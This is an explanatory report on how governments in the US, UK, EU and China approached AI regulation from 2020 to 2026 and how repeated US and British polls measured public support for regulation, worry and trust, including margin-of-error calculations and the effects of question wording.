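# Government and Public Attitudes to AI Regulation, 2023–2025, and How to Measure Policy Interest

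## Where governments stood before 2023, and what would count as a shift

AI regulation consists of the laws, agency rules and official guidance that governments use to try to control how companies and public bodies build and use artificial intelligence. Some of it is statutes written specifically for AI, but much of it is older law on privacy, discrimination, consumer protection or product safety, which applies to an AI system as it does to any other product or decision.

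Between 2023 and 2025, AI regulation moved from specialist offices to heads of government and national legislatures. The European Union passed a broad AI law. In the United States, federal policy turned toward deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills, according to *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. A common account of these years, that governments generally agreed to leave AI alone and changed course after ChatGPT, needs checking against what each government was doing beforehand.

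### The position before ChatGPT

*Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020) instructed federal agencies to avoid any action that would "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". Russell Vought issued it in November 2020 as head of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews agencies' rules. Before writing a new rule, an agency had to decide that federal regulation was necessary. It then had to weigh the rule's effect on innovation and compare the AI system's risk with that of whatever it would replace. If the AI lowered the overall risk, the rules should presumably permit it. If a rule's costs would exceed its benefits, the agency could do nothing or use softer tools such as guidance, voluntary standards and pilot programs with waivers from existing rules.

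Vought still let agencies write narrow, evidence-based rules against specific risks, and required them to consider discrimination, safety and disclosure. But the default was against new rules, and critics thought it went too far. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* argues that the guidance dwelt on the danger of hampering AI without a comparably broad account of the harms. Vought also wrote that agencies might use their powers against "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative State laws" that stood in the way of a national market. More than five years later, the White House again used the word "burdensome" when it pressed Congress to override state AI laws, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026).

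The guidance may have changed little inside the agencies. The public response from one large agency, the Department of Energy's *M-21-06* (2021), essentially states only that the department had "no information in response". By then Joe Biden had replaced Donald Trump as president, which may explain the lack of information as well as any weakness in the memo does. Biden's officials were more openly concerned about harm but also relied on voluntary measures. In October 2022 the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles without legal force, and in January 2023 the federal standards agency, NIST, published a voluntary risk management framework for companies.

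The British government took a similar position. It published a national AI strategy in September 2021 and proposed six principles for regulators in July 2022, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). On 29 March 2023 it presented a fuller plan to Parliament, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (UK government, 2023), as a white paper, which is a formal statement of what ministers intend to do. At first, ministers planned no new legislation and no new AI regulator. Existing regulators would apply five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions) within their own sectors. They reasoned that a chatbot summarizing an article poses different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice. Ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to "have due regard" to the principles when parliamentary time allowed, unless monitoring showed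 that the scheme worked without one.

The laissez-faire description doesn't fit the European Union well. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a binding AI regulation in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the proposal sorted AI systems by risk, banning uses with unacceptable risks, imposing duties for high-risk ones, and treating the rest more lightly. It was still a proposal at the end of 2022, so no AI-specific EU law was yet binding, though the EU's data protection law already limited some automated decisions.

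China had binding rules on some uses of AI by January 2023. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in effect from March 2022, required certain providers to register their algorithms with the internet regulator and let users switch off personalized recommendations. Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio, video and text, followed in January 2023 and included labeling duties. Part of the purpose of these rules was to control what people could see and publish, whereas safety and rights concerns dominate European debate.

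Even in the US, there were some AI rules below the federal level. Since 2020, Illinois had required employers to tell job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze video interviews. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. The "laissez-faire consensus" was therefore limited to American federal officials and British ministers, who agreed that AI did not yet need a general statute of its own. It did not extend to all the major powers, and existing law still applied to AI in both countries. The British white paper itself describes AI as already subject to a "complex patchwork of legal requirements".

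### What put regulation on the agenda

OpenAI, an American AI company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months many legislators had used a capable chatbot themselves. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including prominent AI researchers. No pause followed, but the letter made the risks of advanced AI front-page news. On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee and proposed that a government agency license the most capable models. Senators of both parties remarked on how unusual it was for the head of a leading company to ask for regulation of its own product.

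These events drew attention to AI regulation, but they explain less of the legislation than their timing suggests. The British white paper came out a week after the open letter, but it grew from the 2022 proposal and was overdue. The EU was already negotiating its law, and ChatGPT probably did more to shape that law's content than to bring it about. The Council, which represents the member governments, and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots.

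The main events after that spring were these, with the 2025 dates mostly from Stanford HAI's chronology:

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs a wide-ranging executive order on AI, which President Trump revokes on returning to office in January 2025.
- 12 July 2024: The EU publishes the AI Act as law, with duties that start in stages.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs an order that makes American dominance in AI, and the removal of regulatory barriers to it, federal policy.
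- 14 March 2025: Chinese regulators issue final rules on labels for AI-generated content.
- 1 July 2025: The US Senate votes 99–1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a spending bill.
- 29 September 2025: California enacts SB 53, which requires large AI developers to disclose safety protocols and report incidents.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an order against state AI laws, a date given in National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026).
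- 20 March 2026: The White House sends Congress a framework for a national AI law that would override many state ones.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs an order on the testing of the most advanced models before release.
- Late June 2026: The Council gives final approval to changes in the AI Act, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Rules for high-risk systems will now start in December 2027 and August 2028.
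- 29 September 2026: The White House announces an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies, covered by Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress, according to Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*.

### Who can make AI law in the United States

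A federal law starts as a bill introduced by a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate. A committee decides whether the bill advances, and most do not. Both chambers must then pass it in identical words, and in the Senate a minority can usually block a vote unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to hold one. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Trump retains the veto, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, and this limits what the new Democratic majorities can enact. Introducing a bill takes only one member, and by September 2026 members had introduced dozens to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Federal agencies can also write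 binding rules, but only under powers that a statute gives them.

States can legislate without permission from Congress because they hold a general power to govern for public health, safety and welfare. Courts call this the police power, and the federal government lacks it. So California can put duties on AI developers even if Congress passes no law on the subject.

Preemption limits state power. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, distinguishes two ways this happens. Congress can say in the statute that it overrides state law, or courts can infer that it does. Courts infer preemption when federal rules fill a field so completely that they leave the states no room, as with nuclear safety, or when the two laws conflict. Laws conflict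 when a company cannot obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Supporters of broad preemption value uniform national rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents value the states' freedom to experiment and argue that state governments answer more directly to voters.

The effect of a preemption clause therefore depends heavily on its wording. Congress can add a savings clause, which a one-page guide from Duke University (2022) defines as a provision that limits preemption by identifying categories of state law that survive. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum and allows stricter state laws, while ceiling preemption overrides them. In the AI debate, a moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a fixed period, and it can remove state rules without any federal rule to replace them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes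 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers one compromise between these approaches, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026.

An executive order is weaker than any of these. It is a written directive from the president, usually to federal agencies, and it has legal force only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). A later president can generally revoke it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives the example of an order on what federal contractors must tell employees about joining unions. Bill Clinton reversed his predecessor's order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009.

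A president also cannot use an order to do what only a statute can. The December 2025 order against state AI laws did not invalidate any of them, as *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI* pointed out in IA Magazine, a publication for insurance agents. It also did not make them easier to challenge in court. The order relied partly on the Federal Communications Commission to set a national disclosure standard, but Congress has never given that agency clear authority over AI development. Sehgal (2026) raised this objection with Vermont's legislators in *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*.

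### Four questions about change

The claim that "governments became more interested in regulating AI" can refer to changes in attention, direction, adoption or substance. Attention is how much officials and the public discuss AI, which can increase even if they want fewer rules. Direction is whether they want tighter or looser rules. Adoption is whether a legislature or agency has adopted anything, and substance is whether what it adopted is binding and enforced. A change in what officials say is rhetorical, even if they are sincere. A substantive change requires new binding duties, or the removal of old ones, and a difference in enforcement.

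Trump's order of 2 June 2026 shows that different measures of a policy shift can give very different answers. The order drew attention and favored more oversight. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that it asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models, the most capable ones, before release. The administration also adopted a policy, since the president signed the order and officials finalized a testing framework in August. But the framework is voluntary, according to the law firm alert *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026), and the government had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Someone who followed only the announcements would see a turn toward regulation, even though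 companies have no new legal duty to submit models for testing.

Whether an action counts as a shift also depends on where the government started. In the United States, where the default was to avoid new rules, a federal statute placing general safety duties on AI developers would be a clear shift, but another voluntary framework would not. British ministers said in 2023 that they might place a statutory duty on regulators, so whether they do is one test of a shift there. The EU had planned binding law since 2021, so the postponement of 2026 is stronger evidence of a change of mind than the passage of the AI Act. In China, another binding rule is continuity unless it raises stringency, meaning how much the rules demand, of whom, and with what penalty.

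## Repeated polls: how public support for regulation moved

Pollsters have asked about AI many hundreds of times, but most of their questions can't show a change in opinion because nobody repeated them in the same words. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed this research in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, with the help of AI SHARE, a Purdue University database that held about 1,800 questions from 218 studies dated 2014 to 2023. They knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of AI attitudes in the United States. They also warned that small differences in terminology can produce very different answers, so comparing one pollster's 2023 result with another's 2025 result is unreliable. Trend questions, which a pollster repeats in the same or nearly the same words, avoid most of this problem.

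Worry about AI, support for regulating it, and trust in the government to regulate it can change independently, though news reports often treat them as one attitude. A person may fear for their job and still oppose new rules because they expect officials to write bad ones, and a daily user of chatbots may want strict safety testing.

### Worry about AI

The longest American series comes from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It recruits its panel by random sampling of home addresses, which gives nearly every adult a chance of selection. The percentages who felt more concerned than excited, from the question-by-question results that Pew Research Center (2026) published and from its breakdown by age, were:

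| Survey dates | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the increase came between December 2022, when Pew ran its survey less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and August 2023. The national figure has barely moved since. December 2022 is a better baseline than 2021 because in 2021 Pew worded the question slightly differently and described AI as "computer programs" that learn human tasks.

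The total has been flat since 2023 because concern fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) divides the answers by party, counting independents with the party they lean toward. The share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in June 2025, in a survey of 5,023 adults. Among Democrats, the share rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Trump's return to office may explain part of the change, since Republicans may worry less about a technology that their own president promotes. But it can't explain most of the rise among Democrats, which happened under Biden.

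Age groups moved in different directions too. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern among people under 30 rose 13 points between 2023 and 2026. Concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell 12 points over the same period.

Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% of Americans chose "more harm" in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. That share fell between 2023 and 2025 while Pew's measure stayed level. Perhaps some people became less convinced that AI was harmful on balance but stayed uneasy about having it in their daily lives.

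Quinnipiac University's polls also point to a rise in concern after the spring of 2025. In March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Some of that increase probably came from people making up their minds, since the share without an opinion fell by 7 points and the share expecting more good than harm fell by only 4. One of Quinnipiac's questions goes back to 2023, and the answers resemble Gallup's pattern. The share of employed adults who were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026.

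The share of people who expect job losses across the economy has risen in all three organizations' polls. In June 2026, Pew found that 71% of adults expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Gallup's figure for the next ten years rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, and Quinnipiac's rose from 56% to 70% in less than a year.

There are many polls on the pace of AI, but most are recent. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from its probability-based panel on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of them thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of the 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026 said AI was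 advancing too quickly. The polls used different wording, so the one-point difference isn't a trend. Both found a similar level of concern in 2026, but they can't show whether it was lower in 2023.

### When a change is larger than chance

Pew's national figure was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Two surveys can differ by that much just because they reached different people.

For a single random sample of 1,000 people with opinion near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points. A comparison between two polls has a larger margin because chance affects both. To combine the margins, square each one, add the squares and take the square root. For two polls of 1,000 people:

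√(3.1² + 3.1²) ≈ 4.4 percentage points

If opinion hadn't changed, two such polls would still differ by more than 4.4 points about one time in 20, so a reported rise from 48% to 52% is within the margin of error. Pew's samples are larger (5,023 people in 2025 and 3,488 in 2026), which reduces the margin to about 2.2 points before allowing for weighting, but its two-point rise is still within that margin.

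Weighting widens the margin. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population in age, education and other characteristics. This usually makes 1,000 respondents about as informative as a smaller random sample. The design effect measures this loss, and the corrected margin is the original multiplied by the square root of the design effect. With a design effect of 1.67, the 4.4 points become about 5.7.

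That design effect comes from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The center, at the University of Pennsylvania, asked a probability-based panel whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The share answering "too little" rose from 65.4% in February–March 2026 (1,330 people) to 67.9% in June–July (1,320 people). The margin of error for the difference is about 3.6 points before accounting for weighting and 4.6 after, so the 2.5-point rise could easily be chance. Annenberg's own 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2.

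The formula slightly overstates the uncertainty here because it assumes separate samples, but 1,241 people answered both polls. Annenberg also compared each of these people's two answers and found an average rise of 3.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to +7.1. The interval barely includes zero, so support may well have risen slightly. Opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose more between the same two surveys, from 48.9% to 60.6%, and the interval for that rise starts at 6.9 points.

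These calculations account only for chance in who ends up in a random sample, not for badly worded questions or for panels of volunteers who differ from other people in ways that weighting fails to correct.

### Support for more regulation

YouGov, a polling company, has the best series on whether Americans want more regulation of AI. It gives people a list of about 40 industries and asks how much more or less regulation each should have. YouGov's *Regulation of Industries* (2023) provides a baseline from February 2023, a few weeks before the open letter calling for a pause. The company repeated the question in YouGov's *Regulation of Industries* (2024) and YouGov's *Industry regulation* (2025). For the AI industry, the percentages were:

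| Survey dates | Much more | Somewhat more | No change | Less | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3–10 February 2023 | 33 | 25 | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| 9–12 September 2024 | 49 | 23 | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| 25–27 August 2025 | 50 | 21 | 8 | 7 | 14 |

Total support for more regulation rose from 58% to 72%, then stayed about level at 71%. All of the growth was in the "much more" group. The "not sure" group hardly shrank, so the increase doesn't seem to have come from undecided people forming a view.

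YouGov (2024) reported that views on most of the other industries on its list had changed little since February 2023, which strengthens this evidence. Support for more regulation of banking, for example, rose only from 50% to 53%. It should have risen much more if YouGov's panel had come to include more people who like regulation in general, or if the 2024 election campaign had made regulation more popular. AI also overtook pharmaceuticals as the industry that Americans most often wanted to regulate more.

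YouGov surveys people who have volunteered for its panel and weights their responses to match the population. It surveyed 2,000 people in 2023 and 2,267 in 2024, but in 2024 it asked each person about only half the industries, so not everyone was asked about AI. In 2025 it asked 512 of its 1,108 respondents about AI. The published margin of error of 4.2 points applies to the full 2025 sample, and the margin for the AI question alone is about 6 points. Even so, the 13-point rise between 2023 and 2025 is about twice what chance would plausibly produce. The one-point fall after 2024 is far too small to interpret.

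By August 2025, about 76% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans wanted more regulation of the AI industry. That gap is very uncertain because the poll had only about 150 respondents from each party, but it is much smaller than the gap on firearms, where the figures were 87% and 30%.

YouGov also asks whether AI itself, as opposed to the AI industry, should be more regulated. In its early 2025 survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, 41% chose "much more regulated". This figure and the 50% from August come from different questions, so the nine-point difference does not show that support rose.

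Support for some regulation was already high in 2023. A May 2023 poll by YouGov and *The Economist*, collected in Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence*, found that 72% wanted the government to regulate AI heavily or somewhat. This is compatible with the 58% from February, because a person can favor some regulation and think existing rules provide enough.

Support for specific safeguards was already high when pollsters first measured it, and it then stayed level. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland briefs people and shows them arguments from both sides before asking for their decision. In its first survey, in early 2024, 81% favored requiring AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, to pass a test before use. In its second, reported in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government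 Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 79% did. Support for government audits of such programs went from 77% to 78%, and support for labels on publicly shared deepfakes fell from 83% to 80%. The first survey covered registered voters, while the second covered 1,202 adults from opt-in panels between 30 July and 7 August 2025, which is one reason to ignore changes of two or three points.

The parties moved in opposite directions here as well. Republican support for testing before use rose from 76% to 84%, and Democratic support fell from 88% to 81%, possibly because the proposal gives a role to the federal government, which had changed hands between the two surveys.

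Demand for regulation has probably risen slightly again since 2025. Quinnipiac found that the share who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put support for more regulation at 66% in October 2026, up six points from December 2025. Navigator advises progressive groups on messaging, but 61% of Republicans in its poll also supported more regulation. If each of its polls had about 1,000 respondents and a design effect like Annenberg's, the six-point rise would be only just outside the margin of error. None of these increases is strong evidence alone, but Quinnipiac, Navigator and Annenberg all found one using different questions and samples.

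Interpreting the questions about whether the government is doing enough needs some care, because the answers depend on policy as well as opinion. A person whose views haven't changed may start answering "too little" after the government drops a rule. YouGov's question has a milder form of this problem, since "more" means more than there is now.

### Trust in the government to regulate

Many of the people who want more regulation don't trust the government to do it well. In a Pew survey of 3,605 adults on 24–30 March 2025, Anderson and Bishop found that 44% trusted the United States a lot or somewhat to regulate AI effectively, while 47% had little or no trust. More Republicans (54%) than Democrats (36%) trusted the United States. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union (54%) than their own country, while 33% of Republicans trusted the EU. Large majorities of both parties distrusted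 China.

This partisan gap was new. Gottfried and colleagues repeated a 2024 question about confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and the share with little or no confidence rose from 62% to 67%. It fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Biden was president during the first survey and Trump during the second, so many people were probably judging whoever was in office more than the technical skill of federal agencies. In both surveys, 59% of respondents overall had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

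The 47% from March 2025 and the 67% from February 2026 come from different questions, one about trust in "the U.S." as one of several powers and the other about confidence in "the U.S. government", so they don't show a collapse in trust within a year.

In January 2026, Fox News (2026) interviewed 1,005 registered voters selected at random from a national voter file. It found that 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a view Fox describes as largely consistent since 2023. Overall trust was therefore low throughout the period, even as Republicans and Democrats switched places as the more trusting party.

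People who distrust the government may still support regulation, because they can want someone else to do the regulating. Navigator Research found that Americans most trusted independent experts, from outside both the government and the AI industry, to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. By contrast, Labow reports that in AP-NORC's September poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either party over the other.

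### Trends outside the United States

British support for regulation was high before ChatGPT existed. In one international survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, British support rose from 66% in 2020 to 80% in 2022, while American support rose from 57% to 66%. The last of these readings dates from October 2022, so at least some of the growth can't be a reaction to chatbots, or to the politicians and executives who began warning about them in 2023.

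Polls by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, span ChatGPT's first two years. The institutes asked about 4,000 people in late 2022, and about 3,500 in late 2024, what would make them more comfortable with AI. The share choosing laws and regulation rose from 62% to 72%, far more than chance would produce with samples that large. The question is narrower than YouGov's, though, because a person can find laws reassuring without thinking that Britain needs more of them.

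British worry also rose. Dreksler and colleagues report that the share of people who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits rose by 5 points between July 2022 and August 2023. The share who were fairly or very worried about automation of their own type of work rose from 18% in 2019 to 28% in early 2025. Trust in the government to regulate AI was as weak as in America. In May 2023, 68% of British adults had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, but a single reading can't show a trend.

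Ipsos, a polling company, asks people in about 30 countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. The average rose from 39% in late 2021 to about half in 2023 and stayed there in 2024. Pew's American series shows a similar pattern of one jump followed by a plateau. But Ipsos uses online panels, which in countries such as India mostly reach people who are more urban and educated than the general population. The set of countries also changes slightly between years. These limitations can't easily explain such a large rise, but they make the global figure a rough estimate.

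### What rose between 2023 and 2025

The clearest change in American opinion was that the share of people wanting more regulation grew by about 13 points between February 2023 and August 2025. YouGov did not ask the question between February 2023 and September 2024, so the rise could have come in the first months of publicity or more gradually. Worry about AI had mostly risen by August 2023. It then stayed flat in Pew's polls and was lower in Gallup's by 2025, so support for regulation cannot have stayed high because worry kept growing. Support for specific safeguards such as testing and audits was close to 80% by early 2024 and had little room to grow. Distrust of the government's ability to regulate AI was already widespread in 2023, and the main change after that was in which party's supporters expressed it.

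A drop in public support for regulation cannot explain the federal government's deregulatory turn in January 2025. Support was at 72% four months before Trump signed his order to remove barriers to AI, and at 71% seven months after it.

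## How firm public support is: question wording, trade-offs and priority

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but hardly any mention AI when pollsters ask them to name the country's biggest problem. The issue has low salience, meaning that it matters little to people compared with other issues. A politician who disagrees with three-quarters of voters on a low-salience issue may lose very few of their votes.

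### A low priority for most voters

Each month, Gallup asks people, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" They answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that 1% or less gave answers in the category "advancement of computers/technology" in every month from March to September 2026. An earlier table (Gallup, 2026) shows the same for each month back to November 2025. In September 2026, 31% named an economic problem, 30% the government or poor leadership, and 10% immigration.

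The tables give only the category's label, which covers technology in general and could include complaints about social media, so the share naming AI may be even lower. But Gallup might file an answer such as "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment. That wouldn't change much, because the two categories together never exceeded about 3% between March and September. People could also name more than one problem, so AI's low share isn't just the result of limiting them to one answer. When Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by phone in July, less than half a percent gave an answer in the technology category, or about six people at most.

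The category was also below half a percent in May 2026. That month, Fox News (2026) found that 77% of registered voters thought it extremely (40%) or very (37%) urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. These results are compatible because Fox's pollsters raised the subject, and respondents could call it urgent without giving up anything else. Gallup's respondents had to think of AI unprompted, as voters mostly do when they choose a candidate or decide whether to call their representative.

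In a randomized experiment by Pew Research Center (2026), people were more likely to choose the economy or health care as their top issue when they were shown a list that included both. In July 2026 Pew asked which one issue people would most like congressional candidates to talk about. Half the sample (1,793 adults) answered in their own words, and the other half (1,761) chose from a list of five issues plus "other". The list raised the share choosing the economy from 27% to 47% and the share choosing health care from 4% to 19%. Each half has a margin of error of about 2.8 points, so chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 4 points. Only 2% of those answering in their own words named technology or AI. Pew left AI off the list, so the experiment can't show how many people would have picked it, but listing it would probably have raised its share too.

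Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that polling by Blue Rose Research, a firm that works for Democrats, ranks AI above guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue. This is consistent with Gallup's table, where those issues are also near the bottom. In September 2026, abortion and the environment each had 1%, the same as technology, and guns had less than half a percent.

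An issue that scores 1% can therefore still matter politically. Abortion and guns change votes because some people refuse to support a candidate who disagrees with them, organized groups mobilize those people, and the parties take clearly different positions. The last condition is mostly missing for AI, so someone who cares a great deal about AI regulation may not know which party to support. In *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026), 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, while 23% agreed with the Republicans and 22% with the Democrats. The next-highest "neither" figure among the 12 issues was 33%, for the budget deficit.

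Congressional staffers have noticed that AI is a low priority for voters. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers in April which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% included AI or data centers (7% of Democratic staffers and 5% of Republican ones), while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. The campaign doesn't seem to have changed this order. In Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 84% of registered voters in October called the economy very important to their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), published the day before the election, describes an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs also ranked well ahead of AI.

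### The same policy in different words

Low salience also makes poll results more sensitive to wording. People who have rarely thought about a policy have to form an opinion during the interview, and much of what they know about it comes from the question.

Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) compiles results from dozens of polls. Public Citizen is a consumer group that campaigns for strict regulation, so it had a reason to choose polls that support its case. The table compares six of the compiled polls with Fox's May 2026 poll.

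| What the pollster asked about | Pollster and date | Sponsor and its interest | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government regulation of AI, with no trade-off | Noble Predictive Insights, April 2025 | The Center Square, a right-leaning news service | 64% in favor |
| Keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup, September 2025 | Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American competitiveness in technology | 80% in favor |
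| Protecting the public or promoting innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | The news organization itself | 80% to 19% for protecting the public |
| A "careful, controlled approach" or getting extremely powerful AI first | Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, July 2024 | The institute itself, which favors regulation | About 75% for the careful approach |
| "Slow, heavily regulated" development | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | The institute itself, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI | 73% in favor |
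| Blocking state AI laws through a military spending bill | YouGov, November 2025 | Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes preemption | 57% opposed, 19% in favor |
| A moratorium on state AI regulation | Echelon Insights, May 2025 | Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposes the moratorium | Nearly 60% opposed |

Support was higher in the questions with a trade-off (about 75% to 80%) than in the question without one (64%). Mentioning a drawback is unlikely to make regulation more attractive, so the difference probably comes from something else, such as the samples or the alternatives on offer. Voters in the Fox poll had to choose between two priorities, and nearly all did. Someone who is unsure whether the government should regulate AI may still prefer "protecting the public" to "promoting innovation".

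Slower development also isn't much of a sacrifice for people who already think AI is moving too fast, as more than 60% of Americans did in 2026. None of these questions was about accepting higher prices, fewer jobs in one's town or a worse product in exchange for safer AI, so the answers don't show how many people would make those sacrifices. They do show that the innovation argument that politicians often make against regulation persuades few voters when a pollster sets it against safety.

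The question about international competition favored the careful approach, describing it as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Respondents could therefore choose this approach because they were worried about China. A stricter test would tell them that American rules might let China take the lead, and then ask whether they still wanted the rules.

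Gallup's 80% is stronger evidence because the Special Competitive Studies Project, which paid for the poll, wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. A result showing that Americans preferred speed would have suited it at least as well. The wording still raised the figure, since few people object to "data security", but Fox also found 80% eight months later using different words.

Even if every question is fair, sponsors can affect the results by choosing which policies to ask about and which answers to put in the headline. Public Citizen writes that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", which goes further than the polls it cites. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 17% said that developers should never build expert-level AI, and another 40% wanted a halt until someone had proved it controllable and safe. Together they are a majority against building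 expert-level AI now, but this doesn't show overwhelming opposition to AI in general. An Ipsos poll in the same collection found that 66% wanted AI development to slow down and that 76% thought people needed to keep up with its advances.

Question wording can hide how low a priority AI regulation is for voters. In a January 2024 poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI because the risks are so large. The question isolated one issue, whereas a real candidate also has a party and positions on taxes, immigration and health care. The result is probably good evidence that the position is popular, but very little evidence of how many votes it would move.

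### Polls on preemption

Polls about federal preemption of state AI laws need particular care, because few people follow the subject and both sides have catchy descriptions of it. YouGov's poll for the Institute for Family Studies asked about blocking state regulation through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy law. Some respondents may have objected to putting an AI measure in a military bill, whatever they thought of the measure. About a quarter of respondents neither supported nor opposed the proposal. Among Trump voters, 43% opposed it and only 25% supported it, while 70% of Kamala Harris voters opposed it.

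In Common Sense Media's poll, nearly 60% of likely voters opposed a moratorium on state AI regulation, while 81% agreed that Congress should not ban states from making or enforcing their own laws on children's safety and privacy online. This comparison isn't a randomized experiment, and the second question is narrower, so some people may have sincerely opposed blocking states' child-safety laws while accepting a moratorium on other AI rules. But quoting the 81% as opposition to preemption in general overstates that opposition by more than 20 points.

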